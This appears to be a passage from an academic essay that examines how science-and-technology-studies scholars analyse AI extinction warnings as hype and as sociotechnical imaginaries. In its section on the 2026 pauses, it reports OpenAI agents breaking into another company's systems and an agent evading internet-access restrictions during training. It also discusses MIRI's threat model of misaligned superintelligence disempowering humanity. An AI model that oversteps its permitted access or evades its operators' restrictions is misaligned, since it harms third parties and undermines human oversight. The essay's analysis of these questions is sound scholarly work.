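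Politicians continued to borrow authority. In a House of Lords debate in July 2023, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), a peer quoted the extinction statement and compared its signatories to people shouting "Fire!" Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened another debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), by citing the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". A security chief knows about threats but is new to AI, so Galanos's concept still describes part of what happens in Parliament.

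### What AI researchers answer when asked

Surveys cover far more researchers than signed the statement, but two of the best known seem to contradict each other. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers from universities, companies and government in over 90 countries. The team asked them an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand, with Karanam doing most of the sorting.

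Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%. Karanam concludes that only a small minority worry about extinction and that most researchers regard AI as a normal technology. She adds that slightly more, 4.0%, mentioned alignment and control. Two more of her categories, superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), also touch on the subject. Together, the four categories cover at most 10.4% of answers, because one answer could fall into several categories.

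In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one version of the question, it asked them how likely they thought future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

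Both results can be true of the same people. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% and a flood of misinformation at near certainty may say that misinformation worries her most. The London team's question let respondents name what was most on their minds, and few named extinction. AI Impacts asked its respondents for a probability of extinction, and someone who had never thought about it could still write down 5%. Karanam's figures therefore do not show that most researchers think the risk is negligible, nor do the AI Impacts figures show that most of them are very worried about it.

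Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, and that even well-qualified commentators on AI forget this. Huw Price is a philosopher and a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, but his principle does not depend on who states it. By that standard, a 5% chance of extinction would matter a great deal even if nobody ranked it first. The 5% figure is weak, however, because the median rose to 10% when AI Impacts asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI, a narrower event that cannot be more likely. The estimates are therefore better evidence of respondents' unease than of the probability.

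### Whether anyone replied

No AI safety researcher is known to have published a reply to Galanos's article. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), which catalogues the reasons people give for doubting the danger, is probably the closest safety writers have come to engaging with STS on this subject. It cites many press articles and blog posts, including a *Guardian* article on the need for democratic discussion of AI, co-written by the STS scholar Jack Stilgoe.

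Safety researchers also use an argument about expertise, but they apply it to experts who are less worried about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe, and suggests that this gap in knowledge influences their judgement. The causation could equally run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The argument closely resembles Galanos's, because both explain an opinion about AI by what the people who hold it have not studied. But nothing suggests that the idea came from STS.

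Philosophers who examined the sceptics' case two years later also found little to engage with. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that hardly any scholarly publications set out a rigorous and systematic position against the existential-risk argument, and names a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. Galanos's article would not fill that gap, because he studied who was speaking and what governments did about it, which left safety researchers with little to answer. His policy recommendation was more awkward for both sides, because when governments listened to AI experts in 2023, as he had asked, some of the most eminent told them to worry about extinction.

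## Extinction warnings studied as hype

Sociologists of expectations are interested in the effects of the 2023 warnings, whether or not the warnings were true, more than in who signed them. Several have concluded that extinction warnings work as a form of hype. Critics outside the field often treat that label as a reason to disbelieve the warnings, but most of them don't give enough argument to justify this.

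### How a promise becomes an obligation

Harro van Lente's promise-requirement cycle has four steps.

1. Scientists or entrepreneurs make a broad promise about a technology that does not work yet. Nobody can check it, so sponsors judge whether it sounds plausible and whether they can afford to miss out. The promise brings in money and legitimacy, along with a protected space where researchers can fail for a while without losing support.
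2. Sponsors, users and regulators turn the promise into specific requirements. Researchers must now deliver what they had offered as a possibility, and their rivals feel they have to pursue it too.
3. Sponsors compare the results with the requirements. If the results fall short, the promoters repair the story, for instance by moving the date or narrowing the target.
4. If enough sponsors accept the repair, a revised promise starts the cycle again.

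Expectations can be repaired because people hold them at several levels. The innovation researchers Ruef and Markard distinguish hopes for a single project, hopes for a whole field, and ideas about a technology's place in society. Hopes for a project can collapse quickly, while the broader ones last much longer. In *Ask Me Anything*, the political scientist Jascha Bareis (2026) describes a case that fits. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot, released in August 2022, gave wrong answers and flopped. This did little to discourage interest in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November with the same tendency to make things up, and which had gained 100 million users by February.

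Investors also help to produce the promises. According to Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, many investors urge founders to describe their product as ambitiously as they can to survive competitive funding rounds. An entrepreneur who exaggerates may therefore be doing what investors asked.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

A warning can pass through the same cycle, because it is also a claim about what a technology will be able to do. The March 2023 pause letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Anyone who takes this question seriously must think that AI companies could build such minds, which is also the companies' most ambitious promise. The letter could therefore encourage investment as well as regulation.

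Officials then began to turn the warnings into requirements. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the letter and the one-sentence extinction statement, described his worries to the US Senate twice that year, and in October 2024 the Commission chose him to help lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety testing and legal liability on large developers. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

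Van Lente's cycle does not quite fit this history. In his cases, the people who make the promise receive the resources and owe the results. Here, the people who gave the warnings gained influence, but the duties they proposed would have fallen on the companies. Bareis reports that large technology companies lobbied against SB 1047, which counts against the view that the warnings were only advertising for those companies. A critic could plausibly reply that a company may welcome a vague warning, which makes its product sound powerful, and still oppose a specific law that would turn the warning into a requirement.

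Warnings are also hard to discredit. The pause letter failed in its immediate aim, but its signatories could still believe everything they had written about the danger. An extinction warning without a date is even harder to discredit, because every quiet year is compatible with it and its supporters can credit their own precautions. However, a geologist's warning that a fault will produce a major earthquake within the next century is also hard to refute soon, and it can still be true.

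### Critics who feed the hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches in the STS department at Virginia Tech, applied the analysis of hype to critics of technology. His 2021 blog post, *You're Doing It Wrong*, criticized what he called "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains the term as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around the technology it attacks. If a company boasts that its advertisements can control what people think, and a critic objects that mind control is dangerous, the critic has accepted the company's claim that the advertisements work.

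*To Be, Or Not To Be?* applies the idea to emotion AI, software that its makers claim can detect what people feel. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on the danger of mass emotional manipulation. Campaigners later drew attention to harms the software was already causing, for example in hiring. The paper calls the earlier concern a "wishful worry", David Brock's term for "problems that it would be nice to have". A law against mass manipulation would not help a job applicant whom a faulty system has marked as nervous.

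The example is convincing because there are good reasons to think emotion AI cannot do what its makers claim. The disagreement about extinction is over what future systems will be able to do, so someone who calls the warning criti-hype has already taken a side. Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* openly takes a side in its discussion of the pause letter. It accepts that AI is dangerous but locates the danger in surveillance, data theft and resource extraction, and it blames the media for repeating the letter's dramatic claims.

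Journalists also changed the term's meaning. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode based on Vinsel's post, suggests that people talk of ruin when they are "selling something". The episode also admits that its makers have often been fond of this kind of doom, which is closer to Vinsel's point. He was describing critics who depend on other people's exaggerations and need not profit from the product. A chief executive who warns of extinction is promoting his own technology, whatever he believes, and we can infer little about the motives of one group from evidence about the other.

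### Four building blocks and nine uncertainties

Bareis has made the most detailed study of the chatbot hype. He coded the metaphors and motifs in the websites of six companies that offer chatbots, the public statements of 17 prominent figures, and 86 *New York Times* articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. He found four building blocks of the hype.

- "Strategic ignorance" means presenting chatbots as sources of knowledge, as OpenAI did when it invited visitors to "Ask me anything", although the underlying models predict likely sequences of words.
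- "The weird and eerie" covers the fascination with chatbots that seemed to have a dark side. A reporter published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife.
- "The battle" is the portrayal of competition between technology companies as a fight or a race.
- "Crossing the line of the normal" is the move from products to salvation or apocalypse, and Bareis places the pause letter and the extinction statement here.

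Bareis's evidence on the battle metaphor complicates the idea that executives direct the hype. He found that the newspaper used the metaphor more than the chief executives did, and he quotes Google's Sundar Pichai as uneasy about the word "race". He concludes that companies, journalists, politicians and readers produce hype together. To explain the readers' part, he draws on the French theorist Guy Debord, who argued in *The Society of the Spectacle* (1967) that people in modern capitalism watch images of life instead of living it. Bareis argues that readers follow the contest between companies like spectators in an arena and come to feel that they can only watch. He keeps much of Debord's critique but applies it to one episode within a form of society that Debord attacked as a whole.

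Bareis's list of public figures is the weak point of the study. It puts Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who warned about AI, beside Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who called any slowdown that costs lives "a form of murder". All of them drew attention to AI, but that doesn't mean they had the same motives.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) asks why excitement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, has lasted so long. Ordinary hype depends on a closing window of opportunity and fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype promises that civilisation will be transformed at some unspecified time, so investors can keep believing without seeing the result.

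Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine uncertainties that keep the promise of AGI open. Four concern what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and what it is worth. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. The uncertainty about worth is the most concrete. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to regard AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits, a test a company could pass without settling any scientific question. Belsunces Gonçalves also cites the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in 2025, which he calls the largest single funding round by a private technology start-up.

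But the promises are more exposed to failure than Belsunces Gonçalves suggests. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and a forecast with a date can fail. Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that existential fears reinforce calls for unregulated progress, yet he cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". His chronology obscures this opposition, since he places the pause letter six days after Sam Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023. The letter was published almost eight weeks before the testimony, and its signatories wanted OpenAI, among other laboratories, to pause.

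Both definitions assume that the promise is implausible. Bareis defines hype as the promotion of an "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible" development. Belsunces Gonçalves first describes the feasibility of AGI as controversial and later calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". Anyone who classifies an extinction warning as hype in either sense has already judged it implausible, so the classification cannot be evidence for that judgement.

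### A field for hype

The two men helped found a research group on hype. According to *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix 2026), the group began with a double panel that Belsunces Gonçalves ran with Vassilis Galanos at an STS conference in 2024. Galanos has studied what the famous people behind the warnings of 2014 to 2018 knew about AI. The group held its first conference in Barcelona in September 2025. Its members want to study how hype spreads from those who start it to the journalists, politicians and audiences who pass it on.

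Ola Michalec's *Will the bubble burst?* (2025), a report from within the group, also calls for STS scholars to examine their own buzzwords, because they too pitch ideas to funders. Michalec asks whether the field has the platforms to call out nonsense, and who has the authority to separate true claims from false ones. Other hype researchers would postpone that question and study case by case what hype does, without defining it in advance as deceptive or valid. They point out that technologies attract attention unevenly. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public discussion of automation, while programmable logic controllers, which arguably mattered more in factories, received little notice because they were dull to look at.

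Bareis worries that criticism feeds hype by repeating it. In the interview with Hendrix he says that criticising the idea of a rogue AGI also puts it on stage. In his article he recommends ignoring people who promote hype or denying them a platform. If critics must speak, he thinks they should attack the promoter's right to speak, because arguing about plausibility only draws more attention to the hype. This may be sensible advice for a newspaper editor, but it is close to self-defeating for STS as a go-between, because scholars who follow it would avoid the one kind of criticism that a safety researcher could answer with evidence.

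### Habermas and the duty to give reasons

*Talking existential risk into being* (2024), by Salla Westerstrand and colleagues, draws more directly on continental philosophy. It uses the theory of communicative action developed by Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure in the second generation of the Frankfurt School. Habermas distinguished speech meant to reach agreement from strategic speech, which people use to get a result. Someone who speaks to reach agreement claims that her statement is true, that she sincerely means it, and that it is right for her to say it under norms she and the listener both accept. Habermas called these claims to truth, truthfulness and rightness. The listener may challenge any of them, and the speaker then owes reasons.

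Westerstrand and colleagues examined what they call the Existential Threat Argument, the claim that AI may or even inevitably will surpass human intelligence, and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. They judged that the argument falls short on truth, truthfulness and rightness, and warned that it could steer AI development towards the economic interests of a few.

Safety researchers could reply to each charge. They could defend the argument's truth by repairing its premises, for example, or defend their sincerity by pointing to what they have given up for their beliefs. Sociologists of expectations add an account, missing from Habermas's scheme, of what a statement does whether or not it is valid. A true and sincere warning can still attract reckless investors, and a bad argument can lead to a useful safety test. But in Bareis's version the sociologist no longer has to answer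 the speaker. Attacking a person's right to speak challenges only rightness and leaves the truth of the warning unexamined. Bareis does not always follow his own advice. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the unstated assumptions behind existential AI risk, which gives safety researchers something to contest.

### Effects, motives and truth

Commentators often fail to distinguish three claims about extinction warnings: that they promote AI companies, that the people who issue them are insincere, and that they are false. A warning can promote a company and still be sincere and true. Talk of house fires raises a smoke alarm company's sales, but its managers may believe the warnings, and houses do burn. If a manager dishonestly exaggerates the danger, the same number of houses still burn.

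If a company would issue a warning for its promotional value whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence of danger. An observer can therefore reasonably give little weight to Altman's signature on the extinction statement.

The evidence that extinction warnings have promotional effects is weaker than critics often assume. Bareis concedes that he did not measure investment or share prices, so his evidence concerns attention. The huge investment in OpenAI does not show that the warnings attracted money, because investors also saw a fast-growing product, and nobody has separated the effect of fear on investment from the effect of hope for profit.

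Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. They worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, and reading about catastrophe did not make them care less about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. It does not show how repeated coverage affects a minister's agenda or a foundation's budget, and Bareis's complaint concerns such effects.

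The case for insincerity is weaker still. Bareis borrows Harry Frankfurt's idea that a bullshitter is indifferent to whether what he says is true, and does not claim that promoters lie. (Frankfurt, an American philosopher, has no connection with the Frankfurt School.) To show indifference, one would need to know that a speaker would have said the same thing if he had believed the opposite. Websites, blog posts and newspaper interviews can rarely show this. Private messages, or decisions that involved a sacrifice, would be better evidence.

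Some writers conclude that extinction warnings are false because they are hype, without noticing that this does not follow. Price discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about extinction with serious discussion of "actual risks". This wording assumes that extinction is not an actual risk, which is the point in dispute. Tech Policy Press' *As the AI Bubble Deflates* quotes the political scientist Milton Mueller, who says that if the threat model is unrealistic, the policy responses will be wrong. He may well be right, but showing that the threat model is unrealistic requires an argument about AI, which the study of hype does not provide.

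Little of the STS work has reached the other side in these exchanges. Price, who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk, answered a journal editorial, and Hoes and Gilardi, who are political scientists, tested a popular objection. Neither reply addressed van Lente's cycle or Vinsel's idea of criti-hype.

### The pauses of 2026

If the warnings are marketing, we would expect companies to talk about danger and carry on as before. They did so in 2023, when, as Bareis notes, "none of the companies paused their AI development". But one of them, OpenAI, paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

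A second pause went further. In September an agent in a training run evaded restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI said it would halt all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its operators' limits in internal tests.

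Withholding a finished product is an expensive way to advertise it, so the decisions are some evidence that people with authority at OpenAI took the danger from their own agents seriously. This counts against the claim that company warnings are merely insincere. The decisions are weaker evidence that these people feared extinction, because a company can fear a break-in or a lawsuit without believing that AI will end humanity. They also make it harder to treat every warning about uncontrolled AI as a fiction about the distant future.

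The open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026 is much harder to explain by a desire for publicity, because most of the signatories, unlike the people in Bareis's sample, had no prominent public platform. But the letter alone could not convince a determined sceptic, since signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than shelving a product, and many employees of AI companies own shares in them.

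The sceptic's best reply is that companies can act on real concern and still profit from it, and that competition will favour those that do both. OpenAI paused after an incident that exposed it to legal action and political anger, and a prudent company selling ordinary software might have done the same. A model too dangerous to release also sounds like a very powerful one, so a pause can both reassure regulators and impress investors. Marché Arends, a journalist associated with the hype studies group, made a similar point in March 2026 when she sarcastically praised Anthropic for a "PR masterclass" in turning tension with regulators into a show of virtue.

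The marketing reading may be correct about the warnings' effects, but it fits almost any behaviour. If continuing development is taken to show that the warnings were empty, and stopping to show that they were good publicity, the companies' conduct can't count for or against the reading. Belsunces Gonçalves similarly objects that nobody can check the promise of AGI in the present. To make the marketing reading testable, a sceptic would have to say in advance what would change her mind, such as a company staying paused while its rivals overtake it.

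## Rival visions of artificial general intelligence

Companies promise investors a product and describe the society it is supposed to bring about. Sociologists of expectations mainly study the promises, while scholars of sociotechnical imaginaries study the imagined society. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept of imaginaries, illustrates the difference with Industry 4.0, a German plan for networked factories. The expectations were the gains that trade associations promised their members, such as more efficient processes. The imaginary was a shared picture of Germany's future as a competitive industrial country.

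### Two definitions and four stages

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's concept of sociotechnical imaginaries has two definitions, which are easy to confuse. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, quotes the 2009 version, in which imaginaries are "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" reflected in a nation's scientific and technological projects. In *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), Jasanoff redefined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She added that people who share such a vision expect advances in science and technology to make a certain social order possible, and that order to support further advances.

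The 2015 definition added the word "desirable". Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, credits what appears to be the 2015 wording to 2009. The error matters a little because Barkett claims to extend the concept from nations to private firms, which Jasanoff had already done in 2015, as Barkett acknowledges elsewhere in the paper. The new part is the application to companies developing AGI.

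Jasanoff's concluding chapter describes four stages by which an imaginary takes hold.

1. Origins: an individual or a small elite imagines a future that science and technology could bring about. The STS scholar Stephen Hilgartner calls this a vanguard vision.
2. Embedding: the vision becomes part of laws, budgets, buildings and habits, so that people start to depend on it.
3. Resistance: opponents criticise the vision or propose another. In one dispute that Hendriks and colleagues describe, supporters of coal power promised secure domestic energy, and their opponents answered with a cleaner and more democratic energy system.
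4. Extension: the vision travels to new places, where people adapt it. After the Second World War, Austrians reworked foreign ideas about nuclear energy to suit a peaceful and neutral country.

Many visions never get through all four stages. In Sweden, technical experts and some policymakers backed plans to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, but the plans did not win wider support. According to *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from Jasanoff's Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, one person's vision becomes an imaginary only when others come to share it and people begin working to make it real.

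A manifesto is thus evidence of a vision, but it is not enough to show that an imaginary exists. The programme's *Methodological Pointers* recommend combining documents with images, interviews, observation, studies of controversies and comparisons between countries, and warn that official texts favour the imaginations of elites. Most of the work on AI relies on documents alone.

### Governments, manifestos and chief executives

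Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach stayed closest to the original use of the concept. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), they analysed the national AI strategy documents of China, the United States, France and Germany. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary (*The Stories We Govern By*, 2025), all four governments called AI revolutionary, placed it in a long history of technical progress and presented it as something their society needed. They described its arrival as inevitable and its effects as uncertain, and concluded that their country needed leadership. The futures they imagined differed with each country's culture, politics and economy.

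Bareis and Katzenbach argue that national AI strategies produce a lock-in, because governments want returns on their investments and citizens expect leaders to keep their promises. Harro van Lente described the same mechanism in research funding. The concept suits these strategies well, since a government that publishes one can also fund it. The four stories may be so alike because the governments reached the same view of AI separately, or because officials read one another's strategies and copied the form.

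Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compared three camps in the dispute over AI risk, using one text to represent each. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, represents people worried about extinction. Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), published in 2022, represents critical scholars, who concentrate on present harms. They asked the same questions of each text, grouped under four dimensions: its vision of the future, its view of social order and values, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

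The three camps want different things. MIRI puts human survival first and calls for an international "off switch" for superintelligence development. Andreessen wants unlimited growth led by entrepreneurs and sees regulators as an obstacle. DAIR wants technology that is accountable to marginalised communities, would pay members of those communities to take part in research, and regards a decision not to build something as a legitimate result.

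Oldenburg and Papyshev also conclude that all three visions are deterministic, but this part of their analysis is weaker. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments intervene, Andreessen expects abundance unless they interfere, and DAIR expects inequality to deepen unless communities organise. These forecasts are conditional on what people do. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient who doesn't take antibiotics is not a determinist, and she says it because she believes the patient has a choice. The comparison better supports a narrower finding, that each camp treats the present as a turning point and accepts only its own remedy.

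Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for the same assumptions in policy. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories, which assumes that officials can recognise the risks in advance. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations as a regulatory threshold, which treats scale as a measure of danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. They have found a resemblance between manifestos and policies, but an official could have chosen a computing threshold because it is easy to measure.

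A larger body of texts would also show more clearly who shares which vision. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Bakiner's 2023 study of 302 responses to the draft AI Act. He found that interest groups disagreed with lawmakers, and often with one another, about what AI is and how far the law should steer it.

Barkett studied two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how an author's wording supports a position of power, and found four rhetorical moves in both essays.

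- In the self-exemption move, the author distances himself from prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
- Teleological naturalisation makes AGI look like the next step in history. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and puts the Intelligence Age after them. He compresses decades of research, rivalry and investment into the words "deep learning worked".
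- Through qualified acknowledgment, the author admits a risk and immediately outweighs it. Altman writes that "it will not be an entirely positive story, but the upside is so tremendous" that people must learn to navigate the dangers.
- Implicit indispensability means describing a future that nobody could reach without companies like the author's, while leaving out investors, revenue and competitors.

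Two rivals with different temperaments made the same moves, so Barkett infers that the moves come at least partly from their companies' position. He concedes that imitation and shared market pressure may have contributed. A third essay, by an enthusiast with no stake in an AI company, would have helped test this inference. If that writer made the same four moves, the executives' position would not explain them.

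Barkett is more careful than Oldenburg and Papyshev about what to call an imaginary. The study contains no evidence of how readers received the essays, so Barkett treats them as attempts to establish a shared vision. The study also leaves out what the companies did. Altman's sentence about risk may not have mattered to his essay's argument, but OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and an analyst who reads only the essay would miss this.

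### One passage, coded

Oldenburg and Papyshev quote two sentences from MIRI's *The Problem*. In one, MIRI states that goal-oriented behaviour "is economically useful" and that the leading AI companies are explicitly trying to achieve it in their models. In the other, it states that misaligned artificial superintelligence "will be motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity", and adds that this may happen directly or as a side effect.

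| Dimension | Question | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | What will society look like, and is AI a solution or a threat? | AI is a threat. Humanity loses its power and then its existence. There is no picture of a good society. |
| Social order and values | Who shapes the technology, and who wins or loses? | Companies shape it because it is profitable. Humanity loses as a whole. |
| Role of science and technology | Does AI continue earlier progress or break with it? | It starts as a commercial product and becomes an agent with its own motives, which is a break. |
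| Determinism or agency | Is the outcome fixed, or can people change it? | Companies are choosing to build goal-directed systems. Once a misaligned superintelligence exists, what it will do is fixed. |

In the coded passage, companies act, and later the machine does, but voters, workers and governments do nothing, and "humanity" suffers as a single body. A reader who notices this can ask who would pay for a halt, or whether customers could manage with systems that do not pursue goals of their own. Elsewhere in the text, MIRI does give governments a role, because it wants them to build the off switch, so a short passage can make an author look more one-sided than they are.

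The coding also depends on who does it. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote the sentence about economic usefulness to show that, for MIRI, humans no longer lead technological development. But the sentence describes companies deliberately pursuing something they think will be profitable, so another analyst could just as well cite it as evidence of human agency. Oldenburg and Papyshev do not report having a second person code the texts, which would have shown how often coders would disagree.

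None of the four questions concerns the reasoning. MIRI's second sentence depends on the inference that a system with the wrong goal would gather resources and push people aside. If researchers found that highly capable systems trained to pursue goals nearly always let their operators switch them off, that would cast serious doubt on MIRI's sentence but would not change any cell in the table.

### Can a feared future be an imaginary?

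The 2015 definition describes an imaginary as a vision of a desirable future, but MIRI warns of human extinction, which nobody there desires. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote the definition and apply it to MIRI without discussing this mismatch, except to say that the concept has always been closely tied to risk in other fields.

That remark is correct. Jasanoff herself allowed for fear when she added "resistance against the undesirable" in brackets later in the same introduction. CASTAC (2024), a blog on the anthropology of science and technology, quotes this version in a post about the Netherlands, where people who live with the threat of flooding trust the country's engineers. Nuclear power is another example. Workshop slides published by the Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) compare how three countries framed its risks. Americans feared runaway accidents, Germans feared irresponsible and catastrophic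 damage, and South Koreans feared depending on others for energy. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society uses the phrase "negative imaginaries" for the crises and national decline that Western governments have invoked when asking for money for science.

In most of these cases, however, people expected technology to protect them. Dutch engineers hold back the sea by building more, American regulators meant to contain nuclear power so that the country could keep using it, and governments that feared decline funded laboratories. This fits the other half of Jasanoff's definition, in which advances in science and technology make the good society possible. MIRI, by contrast, wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The concept accommodates fear of a technology more easily than a wish to do without it. DAIR's view that people may refuse to build a system raises the same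 problem, although the two organizations otherwise have little in common.

Other people who worry about extinction fit better. A researcher who believes solving alignment will let humanity enjoy the benefits of superintelligence has a desirable future in mind and expects to reach it through science. An analyst who gives this researcher and MIRI the same label will miss a disagreement that matters a great deal to both, about whether to respond to dangerous AI by building better AI or by not building it at all.

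*Between temporalities, imaginaries and imagination* avoids the difficulty by using a wider definition, which includes fears and allows for futures that people regard as "horrendous". MIRI's warning would certainly count. But this definition covers imaginaries of the future in general, and does not require people to expect anything from technology. Analysts who adopt it can study MIRI more easily, but they lose the link between a technology and a social order that made Jasanoff and Kim's concept distinctive. It would be simpler to keep the 2015 definition and describe MIRI's position as resistance, Jasanoff's third stage, to the imaginary of beneficial AGI.

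### Does the analysis test the forecast?

Barkett openly sets aside whether the executives' projections are accurate and asks how people outside the companies could contest them. That is a legitimate choice, but it means that the analysis is not evidence against the projections. An imaginary may contain an accurate forecast. American officials imagined nuclear power as a technology that might run out of control, and in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The study of imaginaries helps to explain why the United States responded to the accident as it did, but estimating the chance of a meltdown was a job for engineers.

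Whether some forecasts come true depends partly on who believes them. If four governments call AI inevitable and spend heavily on it because they believe this, their belief helps bring it about, and they could have decided otherwise. Bareis and Katzenbach's finding is therefore relevant to any prediction about when AGI will arrive. It is much less relevant to how a misaligned system would behave, which depends mostly on how its developers designed and trained it.

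Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, read 31 texts, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by "catastrophists" and five by critics, and three presented several views. They looked for shared assumptions about human nature, agency, the economy and time, and also checked the texts' claims against findings from AI research. For example, they object to comparisons between human and machine intelligence on the grounds that a model such as ChatGPT does not learn from its conversations, because its internal settings are fixed once training ends. A safety researcher can dispute such a claim with evidence, but it is about the chatbots of the time, while the forecast of extinction is about later systems that may be built differently.

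They also rely more openly on continental philosophy than the other studies, which draw on Cornelius Castoriadis and Charles Taylor only through Jasanoff and Kim. They take the idea of a mobilising concept from Reinhart Koselleck, whom some sociologists of expectations also cite. A mobilising concept is a word that promises more than experience supports and recruits people to bring the promised future about. "Artificial intelligence" fits this description. So does any warning about something that has never happened, however well founded, because past experience cannot fully support it. The idea helps explain how people are drawn to a cause, but it does not help anyone decide whether the cause is good.

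### Objections from the governance side

Oldenburg and Papyshev respond to researchers who worry about catastrophe. They propose that governments stop relying on grand forecasts and instead record the harms that AI causes, try out policies on a small scale and revise them. Their proposal draws on American pragmatism, which judges ideas by their practical consequences. It leaves out the continental doubts about technical mastery, since a government that experiments and corrects itself is still trying to steer the technology.

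Oldenburg and Papyshev expect an objection from people who work on governing advanced AI, naming Allan Dafoe, Matthijs Maas, and Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). The objection is that some disasters become visible only when it is too late to learn from them. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer that pragmatic governments can still plan for the worst if they treat it as a hypothesis to test. Their model is the American nuclear regulator, which estimates the probability of accidents and updates its rules after each one. They concede a weakness in this comparison, since regulators have learned from past nuclear accidents, whereas the people who warn of extinction think that humanity would get no second chance. They suggest that most AI failures are small and observable, but leave the question open.

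In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which gave both sides an example. The failure was observable, and OpenAI changed its practice afterwards, as a pragmatist would hope. MIRI could reply that OpenAI learned from the failure only because the agents were not yet capable enough to prevent a correction.

Oldenburg and Papyshev name only works that appeared before their own, so none is a reply to it. It is unclear whether governance researchers worried about catastrophe have since used any of these studies. Bareis and Katzenbach's study would probably be the most useful to them, because anyone who wants an international halt would have to persuade governments that have called AI inevitable and built national plans around it.

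## Actor-network theory and the idea of power-seeking AI

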